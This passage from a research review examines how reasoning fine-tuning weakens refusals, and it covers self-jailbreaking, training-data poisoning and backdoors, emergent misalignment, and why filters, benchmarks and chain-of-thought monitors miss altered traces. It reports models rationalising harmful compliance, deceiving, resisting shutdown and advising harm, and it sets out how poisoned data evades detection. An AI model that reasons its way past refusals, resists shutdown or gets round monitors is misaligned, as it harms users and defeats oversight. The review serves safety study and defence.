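Yan and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside the models, starting with attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and they comply with harmful requests more often with one. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the misalignment rate was 22.9% with reasoning and 15.4% without it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 23.1% and 7.6%.

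When reasoning is switched off, the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning trace would go. As Qwen3-4B began its answer to a harmful request in this mode, certain attention heads put the most weight on that empty space. With reasoning on, the same heads put the most weight on the word that introduces the assistant's turn.

When the researchers disabled these heads, the internal signal for refusal weakened more than when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. This is a causal test, but it measured the signal rather than how many requests the model refused. Fine-tuning on GSM8K hardly changed the heads' behaviour, so they explain little of the harm from training.

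To explain the effect of training, the researchers looked for neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, that might support refusal. They compared the model's activity on harmful requests and on versions that stated a malicious purpose outright. Qwen3-4B refused the explicit versions much more often, so the neurons whose activity rose most on them were the candidates.

Switching these neurons off raised the misalignment rate by 13.26 points on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Mathematical accuracy also fell by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for the random neurons. This is good causal evidence that the neurons support refusals. It is less certain that safety and mathematics specifically share them, because switching off neurons that matter for every task would also damage both. Neurons that are equally active but unrelated to refusal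 would make a better comparison than random ones.

The last part of the explanation is that training on mathematics takes over some of this shared capacity. Let *s* be the average amount by which the neurons' activity shrinks on harmful requests after training, and *m* the average amount by which it grows on mathematics problems. The researchers combine them into a measure of entanglement:

entanglement = 2*sm* / (*s* + *m*)

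This harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are. If *s* and *m* are both 0.4, for example, the entanglement is 0.4. If they are 0.75 and 0.05, their ordinary average is still 0.4, but the entanglement is only 0.09.

The evidence for this part is a correlation between entanglement and the change in misalignment rate, which was 0.89 across eight checkpoints from Qwen3-4B's training on GSM8K. The average for the four dense models was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. But the correlation was only 0.30 in Phi3.5-Mini, one of the models that the careless traces harmed most. Careless traces also raised entanglement in OLMo2-1B, where they did no measurable harm. And eight checkpoints from one run are not independent observations, and two quantities that both grow during training will tend to correlate anyway.

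Zhu and colleagues came closer to a causal test of training's effects. They found a direction in the model's internal state that separates refusing from complying, and penalized movement along it during training. In the two models where the rate of harmful responses had roughly doubled, the penalty brought it back down to 10.0% and 11.3%. This supports the idea that reasoning training shifts the internal state that governs refusals, though it doesn't show that shared neurons cause the shift.

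### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Jailbreaking usually means a user tricking a model into breaking its rules. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes reasoning models that come up with their own excuses for breaking them. When a user asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, then reasoned that the user might be a security professional, and helped. In other cases, models assumed that the question was hypothetical, or reasoned that helping might do some good or that the law might differ where the user lived.

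Yong and Bach tested nine public reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models on subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. An answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail or vague guidance, so these rates can't be compared directly with Yan and colleagues'. Yong and Bach also limited each trace to 500 tokens, which left the models little room to reconsider.

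Three of the nine were Qwen models fine-tuned on s1K-1.1, the clean dataset of 1,000 traces from the previous section. Yong and Bach found none of the common excuses in the dataset, so the models hadn't copied them from it.

The training method may also matter. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved reasoning without weakening safety. Yong and Bach list two models trained only by reinforcement learning. One started from a model already fine-tuned on traces, but the other, UniReason, remains a counterexample.

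In over 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning trace. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. But that test contained only harmful requests, so a model that classified everything as unsafe would have scored 100%.

A simple classifier could still use the internal states of Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but a second classifier could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the connection between recognising harm and refusing, although these models still refused most of the requests.

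### The turning point in a trace

*Reasoning That Leaks, Fine-Tuning That Amplifies* (2026), a University of Bristol study, uses "aha moments" to mean the steps at which a model makes a significant decision or changes its behaviour. The term more often refers to a model noticing its own mistake, but reasoning can also turn for the worse, for example when a model finds an excuse. *HarmThoughts* (2026) can be used to study such turns because it labels each sentence in about 2,000 reasoning traces by whether it moves towards or away from harmful compliance.

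Yong and Bach tested whether the excuse has an effect of its own. In 102 cases, they stopped the model at the excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until it no longer made an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged. They then measured how far each sentence shifted the model's internal state towards compliance and towards perceiving harm. The excuses raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered the perceived harm measure by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed neither by more than 0.2.

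This result also relies on internal signals, but another test examined the model's answers. Just after the model made an excuse, the researchers shifted its internal state back towards perceiving harm. The stronger the shift, the more often the model refused.

However, some of the change appears before the model starts its reasoning trace. After the 7-billion-parameter s1K-1.1 model had read a harmful request, but before it wrote anything, its internal state already leaned strongly towards compliance, while the original model's leaned strongly against it. The excuse may therefore be partly a rationalisation of a decision that training had already made more likely. Between 40% and 80% of harmful answers followed a trace with no excuse, so self-jailbreaking can't fully explain the loss of safety.

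### Fifty examples of safer reasoning

To counter this, Yong and Bach added a little reasoning about safety to the training data. They mixed the 1,000 ordinary traces with 50 from a dataset of responses to harmful requests, each containing a discussion of the request, the relevant policy and why the model should refuse. They then retrained the original model on the mixture. The rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics or science. The same method reduced a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

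About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still had an excuse in the trace, but the model refused anyway. The protection was weaker against users who tried to trick the model, and using all 1,000 safety examples worked little better than using 50. Yong and Bach tested the remedy only on accidental damage, not on data designed to weaken refusals.

### What could an attacker do with this?

These effects are mostly accidental. The developers of the nine reasoning models trained them to be better at mathematics and programming, and the models ended up refusing less often. Yan and colleagues produced the careless traces on purpose, but those traces imitate habits they had found in an ordinary model.

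An attacker could try to cause the same damage using correct answers and no harmful text. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples that weaken safety are harder to filter out than openly harmful ones. Rewarding models for complying with harmful requests can also produce the same sort of excuse, as *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found. Models that had earlier been trained to have a particular character argued that their rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for a model without that training.

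The method would still suit few attackers. Yan and colleagues edited the whole training set, whereas *Thought-Transfer* needed only ten altered traces in 1,000. It is unclear whether so few careless traces would weaken refusals. The effect also ranged from zero to 28 points across models, and an attacker who publishes a dataset can't choose which model others train on it.

The damage is also easy to find with a few hundred harmful requests, because it has no trigger. Anyone who just wants a model without refusals can download one. An attacker who wanted to distort reasoning on one subject would probably see lost refusals as an unwelcome side effect, since they might draw attention to the model.

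Fine-tuning on clean reasoning data can also weaken refusals, which could help an attacker hide tampering. A developer who sees refusals weaken has little reason to suspect that someone altered the dataset. Training a matched control on a trusted copy of the data would show whether clean data causes the same loss, but a developer who assumes the loss is normal may never train one.

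## Why do prompts, benchmarks and data filters miss it?

Developers can find out that a model has stopped refusing by testing it with a few hundred harmful requests. That test would miss a model that still refuses but recommends one company's VPN whenever someone asks about privacy. Developers' other safeguards can miss it too, because a distortion on one subject may not change anything they measure.

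| Safeguard | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing (it only adds instructions) | Faults that the instructions don't affect |
| Refusal test | Whether the model complies with harmful requests | Bad reasoning about harmless requests |
| Output filter | Whether a reply contains prohibited content | Mistaken or biased replies with nothing prohibited in them |
| Benchmark | The share of right answers to a fixed set of questions | Bad reasoning with a right answer, and subjects outside the set |
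| Text-quality filter | How predictable the wording of a training example is | Fluent false statements |
| Model reviewer | Whether another model finds a training example consistent | Alterations that fit the text around them |

### Checks for harmful content

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual defences as filtering the training data, testing the fine-tuned model and moderating its output once it is in use. Companies that sell fine-tuning direct much of this effort at harmful content. Microsoft automatically scans the training data that customers upload to its Azure service, and a sample rejection message lists hate, self-harm and violence as the reasons. Microsoft also tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. According to its developer page *Safety checks*, OpenAI also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

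Such checks can stop someone from training a model on instructions for violence. But neither a chemistry trace with a false rule about aromaticity nor an answer that recommends a textbook contains anything violent or hateful. Making the filter stricter wouldn't help, because it would only flag milder hate or violence.

Some output checks compare the reasoning with the answer instead. Foerster and colleagues mention one, Chain-of-Scrutiny, that detects backdoors about 80% to 90% of the time but triples the cost of each query. *Critical-CoT* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Scrutiny fails when the false steps lead consistently to the attacker's answer. *DecepChain* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can produce wrong but coherent reasoning of this kind that closely resembles normal output.

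A consistency check should therefore work well on a model like Foerster and colleagues', whose traces often solved a different problem from the one its answers addressed. It should work badly on the model that recommended a VPN, because the VPN company appeared in both the trace and the answer.

### Can a system prompt suppress the fault?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Adding one takes almost no effort, so it is a natural first thing to try. No known published work has tested whether a system prompt can suppress a reasoning error introduced by fine-tuning, such as the false rule about aromaticity.

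The closest test is in *BadReasoner* (2025), which describes models fine-tuned to reason at excessive length when a trigger appears. Requesting concise solutions in the system prompt didn't stop them. The paper suggests that the trained behaviour overrides the prompt.

The prompt had an advantage in that test because it asked for the opposite of the fault. A developer who doesn't know about a planted error can only ask generally for careful or truthful reasoning, and a model can reason carefully while still applying a false rule. But the false rule appeared in only 43% of answers on its subject, so it may be easier to suppress than a behaviour that a trigger produces almost every time. Nobody has measured this, although doing so would take only one more run of the original test questions.

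A system prompt can also trigger a fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. They added an inoculation prompt to the training data to contain the Hitler persona. In tests without a system prompt, seven of the ten fine-tuned models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100%.

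Instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back at substantial rates. One harmless instruction about humour had no effect on some models but produced the persona in up to 90% of replies from others, although the models differed only in their random seed. In models trained without an inoculation prompt, some of the same system prompts reduced the fault and others increased it. These experiments concerned a persona rather than a way of reasoning, but they give little reason to rely on a well-meant instruction that nobody has tested on the model in question.

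### The odds of asking the right question

A model with distorted reasoning can score well on benchmarks partly because a test can't reveal a fault on a subject it doesn't cover.

Suppose that the attacker's subject makes up 0.1% of the prompts a tester might choose, and the tester picks 1,000 at random. The chance that at least one of them touches the subject is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But the fault doesn't appear every time. If it appears in 43% of answers on the subject, each random prompt reveals it with a probability of 0.001 × 0.43 = 0.00043. The chance of seeing it at least once is then

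1 − (1 − 0.00043)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 35%

The next table repeats the calculation for the four chemistry and privacy aims in *Thought-Transfer*, using the success rates that Chaudhari and colleagues measured. The 0.1% is still an assumption.

| Planted behaviour | Rate on its subject | Chance of appearing in 1,000 random tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a textbook | 79% | 55% | 3,800 |
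| Recommends a VPN | 69% | 50% | 4,300 |
| False rule about aromaticity | 43% | 35% | 7,000 |
| False claim about VPNs | 22% | 20% | 13,600 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because someone also has to notice the fault when it appears. One wrong statement about aromaticity in 1,000 answers looks like an ordinary mistake, and one mention of a real VPN company looks like ordinary advice.

A tester who knew the subject would need only six questions about aromaticity for a 97% chance of revealing the false rule (1 − 0.57⁶). The choice of questions therefore matters more than their number. A company planning to use a model to teach chemistry should draw its test questions from chemistry lessons, where aromaticity might come up far more often than 0.1% of the time.

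Dubiński and colleagues found gaps of this kind in real models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions for broad misalignment, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. When the questions were reworded to mention fish or the sea, the three that the paper highlights drew misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. At the lowest rate, a tester who had guessed the theme would need about 210 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

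In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on ordinary conversation mixed with insecure code, which made up as much as 90% of the data. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With a system prompt requesting answers laid out like code, the model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. The format of a question can therefore matter as much as its subject, which further increases the number of possible tests.

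### Filters that measure text quality

Since testing the finished model is so uncertain, a developer might prefer to remove altered examples before training. The simplest filters use perplexity, which comes directly from the training loss described earlier:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Some data filters remove examples with unusually high perplexity, on the theory that tampering makes text less natural. This can catch an inserted string of random characters, but it works less well on a false sentence in good English, especially inside a long reasoning trace.

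For example, suppose a trace has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, so its perplexity is 1.65. An attacker replaces 20 of the tokens with a false statement to which the scoring model assigns a very low probability, with an average loss of 5. The trace's average loss rises to 0.52 and its perplexity to 1.69, which is a much smaller change than the differences between clean traces.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. The filter did about as well as deleting traces at random, since a three-point difference could easily be chance with samples of this size.

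*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text in all three datasets, while the filter relies on the opposite being true. Among tweets, median perplexity was 59 for the poisoned examples and 233 for the clean ones. With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two.

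A reversed filter, which removes the most predictable text, would have been quite useful on the tweet dataset, where a random poisoned example had lower perplexity than a random clean one about 90% of the time. But a developer would have to know in advance whether to reverse the filter, and predictable text is often well written and worth keeping. Reversing it wouldn't have helped with *Thought-Transfer*, where the scores of clean and poisoned traces overlapped heavily. The results probably differ because people write tweets, whereas language models write both the clean and the poisoned traces in reasoning datasets.

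More elaborate detectors haven't clearly done better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three methods for finding anomalous text and a model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions detected no poisoned examples. These examples were ordinary-looking questions and answers rather than reasoning traces.

### Asking another model to review the traces

A language model can judge whether a trace makes sense, which a perplexity score can't. Chaudhari and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the consistency of each trace from 1 to 10, without telling it the attacker's goal. They tested it on cruder altered traces, which changed subject abruptly, and on subtler ones, where the added material fitted the context.

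The reviewer caught 4% of the poisoned traces at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones. At a looser threshold that wrongly flagged 14% of clean traces, it caught 41% of the cruder poisoned traces and 18% of the better-hidden ones. The difference between 14% and 18% could be due to chance, so the reviewer may have been unable to tell the better-hidden traces from clean ones.

The comparison also doesn't control for subject. All the poisoned traces were about organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. If Gemini rates chemistry traces differently from the others, part of any difference in flagging comes from the subject. Clean chemistry traces would have been a better control.

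Foerster and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to check each question, trace and answer together for logical inconsistencies. It flagged 98.6% of the altered arithmetic examples, and 63.8% and 66.8% of the examples in the two altered programming sets. But it also flagged 43.9% of the clean examples from s1K. They attribute the lower rates for programming to the similarity of the problems, since solving one can be a legitimate step towards solving another.

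### From rates to counts

If poisoned traces are rare, most of the traces that one of these reviewers flags will be clean. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 traces, of which 10 are altered and well hidden. With the looser threshold, the reviewer flags about 139 of the 990 clean traces (14%) and about 2 of the 10 altered ones (18%). Someone would have to read 141 long traces to find those two. A random sample of 141 traces would contain 1.4 altered ones on average.

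The table gives the same calculation for the other results. The last three rows are for the largest mixtures in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, with 1,000 clean examples and 210 altered ones.

| Altered examples | Clean examples flagged | Altered examples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, strict threshold | 20 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 10 well hidden, looser threshold | 139 | 1.8 | 1% |
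| 10 cruder, looser threshold | 139 | 4.1 | 3% |
| 210, arithmetic | 439 | 207 | 32% |
| 210, first programming set | 439 | 134 | 23% |
| 210, second programming set | 439 | 140 | 24% |

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about documents that a model looks up while answering. When attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber true ones unless the false positive rate is extremely low. If 10 of a dataset's 1,000 traces were altered, a reviewer that caught all 10 would still need a false positive rate of about 1% for half its flags to be right.

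In the example with 10 well-hidden traces, deleting every trace the reviewer flags, without reading them, would leave about 8 altered traces and 851 clean ones. The poisoned share would fall only from 1% to 0.95%. Adding new clean examples might not fix the problem either, because clean data can activate some kinds of poison.

Deletion would have worked much better on the arithmetic attack. It would have left only 3 of the 210 altered examples, and Foerster and colleagues saw no diverted traces in their model when they used 30 altered examples. But it would also have removed 44% of the clean data. In each of the two programming sets, at least 70 altered examples would have remained, making up 11% to 12% of the remaining data.

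Reviewing is also slow. Each call to DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 45 seconds, so checking the 5.7 million examples in OpenMathReasoning one after another would take eight years. Running 1,000 calls at once would cut this to about three days, but the developer would still have to pay for 5.7 million calls.

### Why do reviewers get it wrong?

Many of the false alarms point to real flaws. Clean traces often contain wrong turns, abandoned methods and plain errors, so inconsistency is a poor sign of tampering. Foerster and colleagues note that such traces are still valuable for training.

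Research on models as judges suggests a different explanation for the missed alterations. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, had 17 models choose between a better and a worse answer. In some tests, they inserted a short phrase that imitated hesitation or second thoughts just before the worse answer. The phrase contained no argument, but it lowered accuracy by up to 15% on preference questions and usually by 2% to 9% on factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 79% to 65% on the preference questions.

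Other tests added an invented argument for the wrong answer. A brief, confident endorsement misled the judges most, and text that imitated self-checking misled them less. These results show that text with no logical value can change a model's verdict. They don't fit the idea that judges simply prefer whatever looks most like reasoning, because the endorsements looked least like it.

Prompts that told the judges to put logic first, or to reconsider their choice, raised the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 10% on factual questions. They had little effect on questions of preference, where asking reasoning models to reflect sometimes lowered accuracy by 8%. A planted recommendation is closer to a matter of preference than of fact, so these results aren't encouraging for a reviewer that has to detect one. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether judges could find signs of tampering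 in a long trace, which is a different task from choosing between two answers.

Developers can also train a reviewer on known examples of poison, but it may learn incidental features of those examples. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. The attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt. When the researchers put two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt, a defended Llama 3 model refused the first question in 6% of cases and the second in 90%. The undefended model refused the second question in 4% of cases.

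Single words common in attacks also raised false refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 40% on subjects the defence training hadn't covered. This is evidence by analogy, because the defences had to reject prompts rather than training examples. But a reviewer trained on traces that change subject abruptly could easily learn to look for those changes. It would then miss better-hidden traces and flag legitimate ones that jump between methods.

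### What a single example can't show

Most of these filters check each training example separately. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that examples can each look harmless and still teach harmful behaviour together.

Foerster and colleagues give the example of three pieces of security advice: choose a strong password you can remember, keep important notes where you can find them, and email yourself backups of critical information. Each is reasonable by itself, but someone who follows all three may end up with their only password in plain text in their inbox. A reviewer reading the tips one at a time would have no good reason to reject any of them.

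Reading many examples together should help, and Foerster and colleagues tried a version of this. Using 210 clean examples and 210 altered programming examples, they had DeepSeek-R1 summarise the inconsistency in each flagged example and then group the summaries by cause. Some groups were general, such as 42 incorrect calculations or conclusions, while others were oddly specific, such as 35 errors about the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The specific groups came from the altered problems, but the researchers doubt that anyone without inside knowledge would have recognised them as poison.

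That may be too pessimistic. Roughly a third of the complaints concerned one narrow family of problems, so a suspicious developer could reasonably start there. However, half the examples in this test were altered, and the cluster would be much smaller if only 1% were. The counts are also unreliable, because they add up to 331 while the flagging rates imply only about 232 flagged examples.

### When filters do better

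*Thought-Transfer* found that some kinds of poison are easier to detect than others. The reviewer caught more than twice as many of the cruder traces as of the better-hidden ones. When the aim was to influence answers about privacy, even the better-hidden traces scored lower for consistency than clean ones, presumably because a remark about VPNs is out of place in a chemistry problem. An attacker who targets a subject far from that of the training questions is therefore more likely to be caught than one who targets a closer subject.

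A reviewer that knows what to look for can do far better. Draganov and colleagues gave one a full description of the attack and tested it on four kinds of poison from earlier research. It caught every poisoned example and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would flag all 10 altered traces in a dataset of 1,000 and probably no clean ones.

The same approach caught at most 5.8% of the examples in their own attack, so a full description isn't always enough, and most developers won't have one. They could still list the distortions that would do the most harm in their product and have a reviewer search for each, though nobody has tested this on altered reasoning traces. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well, because some poison leaves nothing in the data that a reviewer can recognise.

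## How far does narrow fine-tuning spread to other behaviour?

The questions an auditor needs to ask a trained model depend on how far the damage has spread. Sometimes it hasn't spread. The textbook recommendation that Chaudhari and colleagues planted through chemistry traces never appeared in answers on other topics, so only questions about chemistry would reveal it. In other cases the model also changes on related tasks. For example, learning to cheat on programming tests makes it more deceptive. Sometimes the model's general character changes and it gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to the training data, in which case a few casual questions might be enough to expose the problem.

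### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best-known case of narrow fine-tuning changing a model's character was accidental. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o to test whether models can describe their own behaviour. The training data was 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was fair, and its own alignment with human values at only 40.

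Because of that second score, the researchers asked the model ordinary questions. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Jan Betley and colleagues published the finding in February 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They called the effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model misbehave broadly.

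GPT-4o almost never gave clearly misaligned answers before the fine-tuning, but afterwards it gave them 20% of the time on a few selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The effect was weaker in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. Among open models, it was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to the abstract quoted by Willison (2025).

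A *Nature* referee objected that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less on the questions the researchers had chosen in advance. In the published *Peer Review File*, the researchers replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. A follow-up study measured a rate of 48% for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code.

The researchers also trained several models for comparison, including one trained on secure code, which stayed normal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a loose control, because fewer than 5% of its prompts match those in the insecure set. Another model was trained to comply with harmful requests, and it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model did. The insecure-code model, however, refused to provide a recipe for napalm. Losing refusals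 and turning malicious are therefore different changes, and a test for one can miss the other.

The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Nature*'s first referee found this striking because it suggests that training strengthens whatever motive would explain the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls this control the one that defines the phenomenon.

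Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the same educational data, did become significantly misaligned when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. So the training was still harmful. Its stated purpose seems to have narrowed the conditions under which the misalignment appeared, and the original tests didn't include those conditions.

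### Bad advice on almost any subject

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned, and insecure code isn't especially effective at doing so. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, it listed robbing a bank first when asked for ways to make money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct answers didn't make it broadly misaligned.

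The OpenAI team counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power didn't count. By this measure, fine-tuning on advice caused similar levels of misalignment in every field, and more than fine-tuning on insecure code.

Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the team counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. But in the mathematics experiment in *Knowingly Wrong*, the worst answers did far more damage than mildly wrong ones. Even so, a data filter that catches only outrageous advice would leave enough bad advice in the data to cause misalignment.

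The same training also worked on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the effect can't simply be safety training wearing off. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a small reasoning model, for wrong answers. This is notable because a reward is a single number and gives the model no malicious text to copy.

### When the model reasons first

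A model that writes out its reasoning has a chance to reconsider before it answers. In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua, Betley and colleagues tested whether this helps. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, with reasoning switched off during training and on during testing.

It didn't prevent the misalignment. The *Peer Review File* gives misalignment rates of 18% after training on the medical advice, 14% after the security advice and 5% after the legal advice. Qwen3-32B also resisted shutdown in 10% of tests, compared with none before the training. A control model trained on correct medical advice was misaligned much less often.

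The training examples contained bad answers but no reasoning traces, yet the fine-tuned model produced bad reasoning to go with its bad answers. This is the reverse of clean-label poisoning, in which the answers in the training data are correct. A developer who checked the training data only for bad traces would not have found the problem.

The bad reasoning was either an open plan to deceive the user or an innocent-sounding justification for a harmful answer, such as the claim that five sleeping pills at once is a normal dose. Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking models also produced justifications, but for complying with harmful requests, whereas the requests here were harmless.

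Chua and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 as a monitor to read the traces and answers. The table covers only cases where the model's final action was misaligned.

| Test | What the trace was like | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Open plans to deceive | Flagged 76% |
| Judging a command that deletes files | Harmless reasoning that contradicts the harmful answer | Flagged 13% |
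| Advice on sleeping pills | False but innocent-sounding claims | Let 87% pass |

The 87% is partly a result of the monitor's instructions. Chua and colleagues told it to flag plans to lie and answers that contradicted the trace, but not claims that would seem suspicious only to someone who knew the facts. GPT-4.1 could presumably have identified taking five sleeping pills as dangerous. The researchers chose this rule because a real monitor can't verify every factual claim. That is true, but a monitor for a medical product could verify some. The result matters more for subjects where the monitor can't check the facts any better than the user can.

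The training changed what the assistant claimed about the pills but apparently did not erase the correct information from the model. When the researchers replaced the usual assistant role with a different, honest speaker, the model's answers to questions about them returned to normal.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger was present. The models often named the trigger in their reasoning traces and described its influence, although no training example had discussed it. When the prompt also contained an irrelevant detail of a similar kind, the models mostly mentioned the real trigger. Reading traces could therefore expose some backdoors, but how often the models mentioned the trigger varied with the training data and the test. An auditor would also first need a prompt that contained the trigger.

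### Harmless examples with broad effects

All of these datasets contained something wrong, even if it was subtle. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* that narrow fine-tuning can spread to other behaviour even when the examples are neither wrong nor harmful. They call this effect weird generalisation, and treat emergent misalignment as one instance of it.

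Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on obsolete bird names, which Clarke and colleagues later used in their dilution experiments, made it behave as if it were living in the 19th century. It said that the United States had 38 states and described the telegraph as a recent invention. Another model, trained only to name one country's dishes, became partisan on a political question connected with that country, a change that someone reading the training data would probably not have thought to test for.

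The most worrying case was a Hitler persona like the one in the previous section. The researchers trained the model on 90 biographical details, each harmless and none unique to Hitler, and it took on the persona and became broadly misaligned. They could make the persona appear only in response to prompts with a particular format, even when 97% of the training examples were ordinary.

Betley and colleagues call a backdoor inductive when the fine-tuning data contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and the model infers both from its existing knowledge. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of a film character who is a villain in an earlier film. When the prompt set the date to the year of the earlier film, the model sometimes adopted the villain's goals, the opposite of those it was trained on.

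A commenter pointed out that the goals in the training data were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognise. The authors agreed, but replied that a developer generally won't know in advance which associations a model can draw on. They added that the training data also supported a benign guess about that year, since the good version of the character mentions having been a protector then.

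Inductive backdoors are also unreliable. In a second experiment, the model had to extend a numbered series of triggers to members it hadn't seen. With some random seeds, its accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, while with others it never improved. Training loss was smooth and similar in both groups, as it was in the *SilentCall* runs with very different success rates. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the loss whether a backdoor had formed.

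Betley and colleagues offer no general way to predict which broad change a narrow dataset will cause, and they didn't test realistic attack conditions or defences. They ran most of their experiments on GPT-4.1 and repeated some on open models. The effects may depend heavily on the model. When Clarke and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on similar bird names tied to a user name, the poisoned data alone had little effect.

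### How much of the spread is real?

Most studies of emergent misalignment reuse the original eight questions and report a single misalignment rate. That rate can rise because the model has become malicious, because training has made it less competent, or because some questions resemble the training data. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a benchmark that tries to separate these causes.

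The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that earlier studies had found to cause the effect, giving 104 combinations. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, leaving out any item on the same subject as the training data. They also trained matched controls, which for 12 of the 13 datasets used the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones.

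For each behaviour, they measured how much of the remaining room for deterioration the training had used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 60% to 80% and abusive content from 1% to 21%, both rise by 20 points, but their shifts are 0.50 and 0.20 because deception had less room to rise. A shift of 0 means no change, and a negative shift means improvement.

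| Behaviour | Shift after bad answers | Shift in controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hostility to human control | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| False statements of fact | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.214 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
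| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
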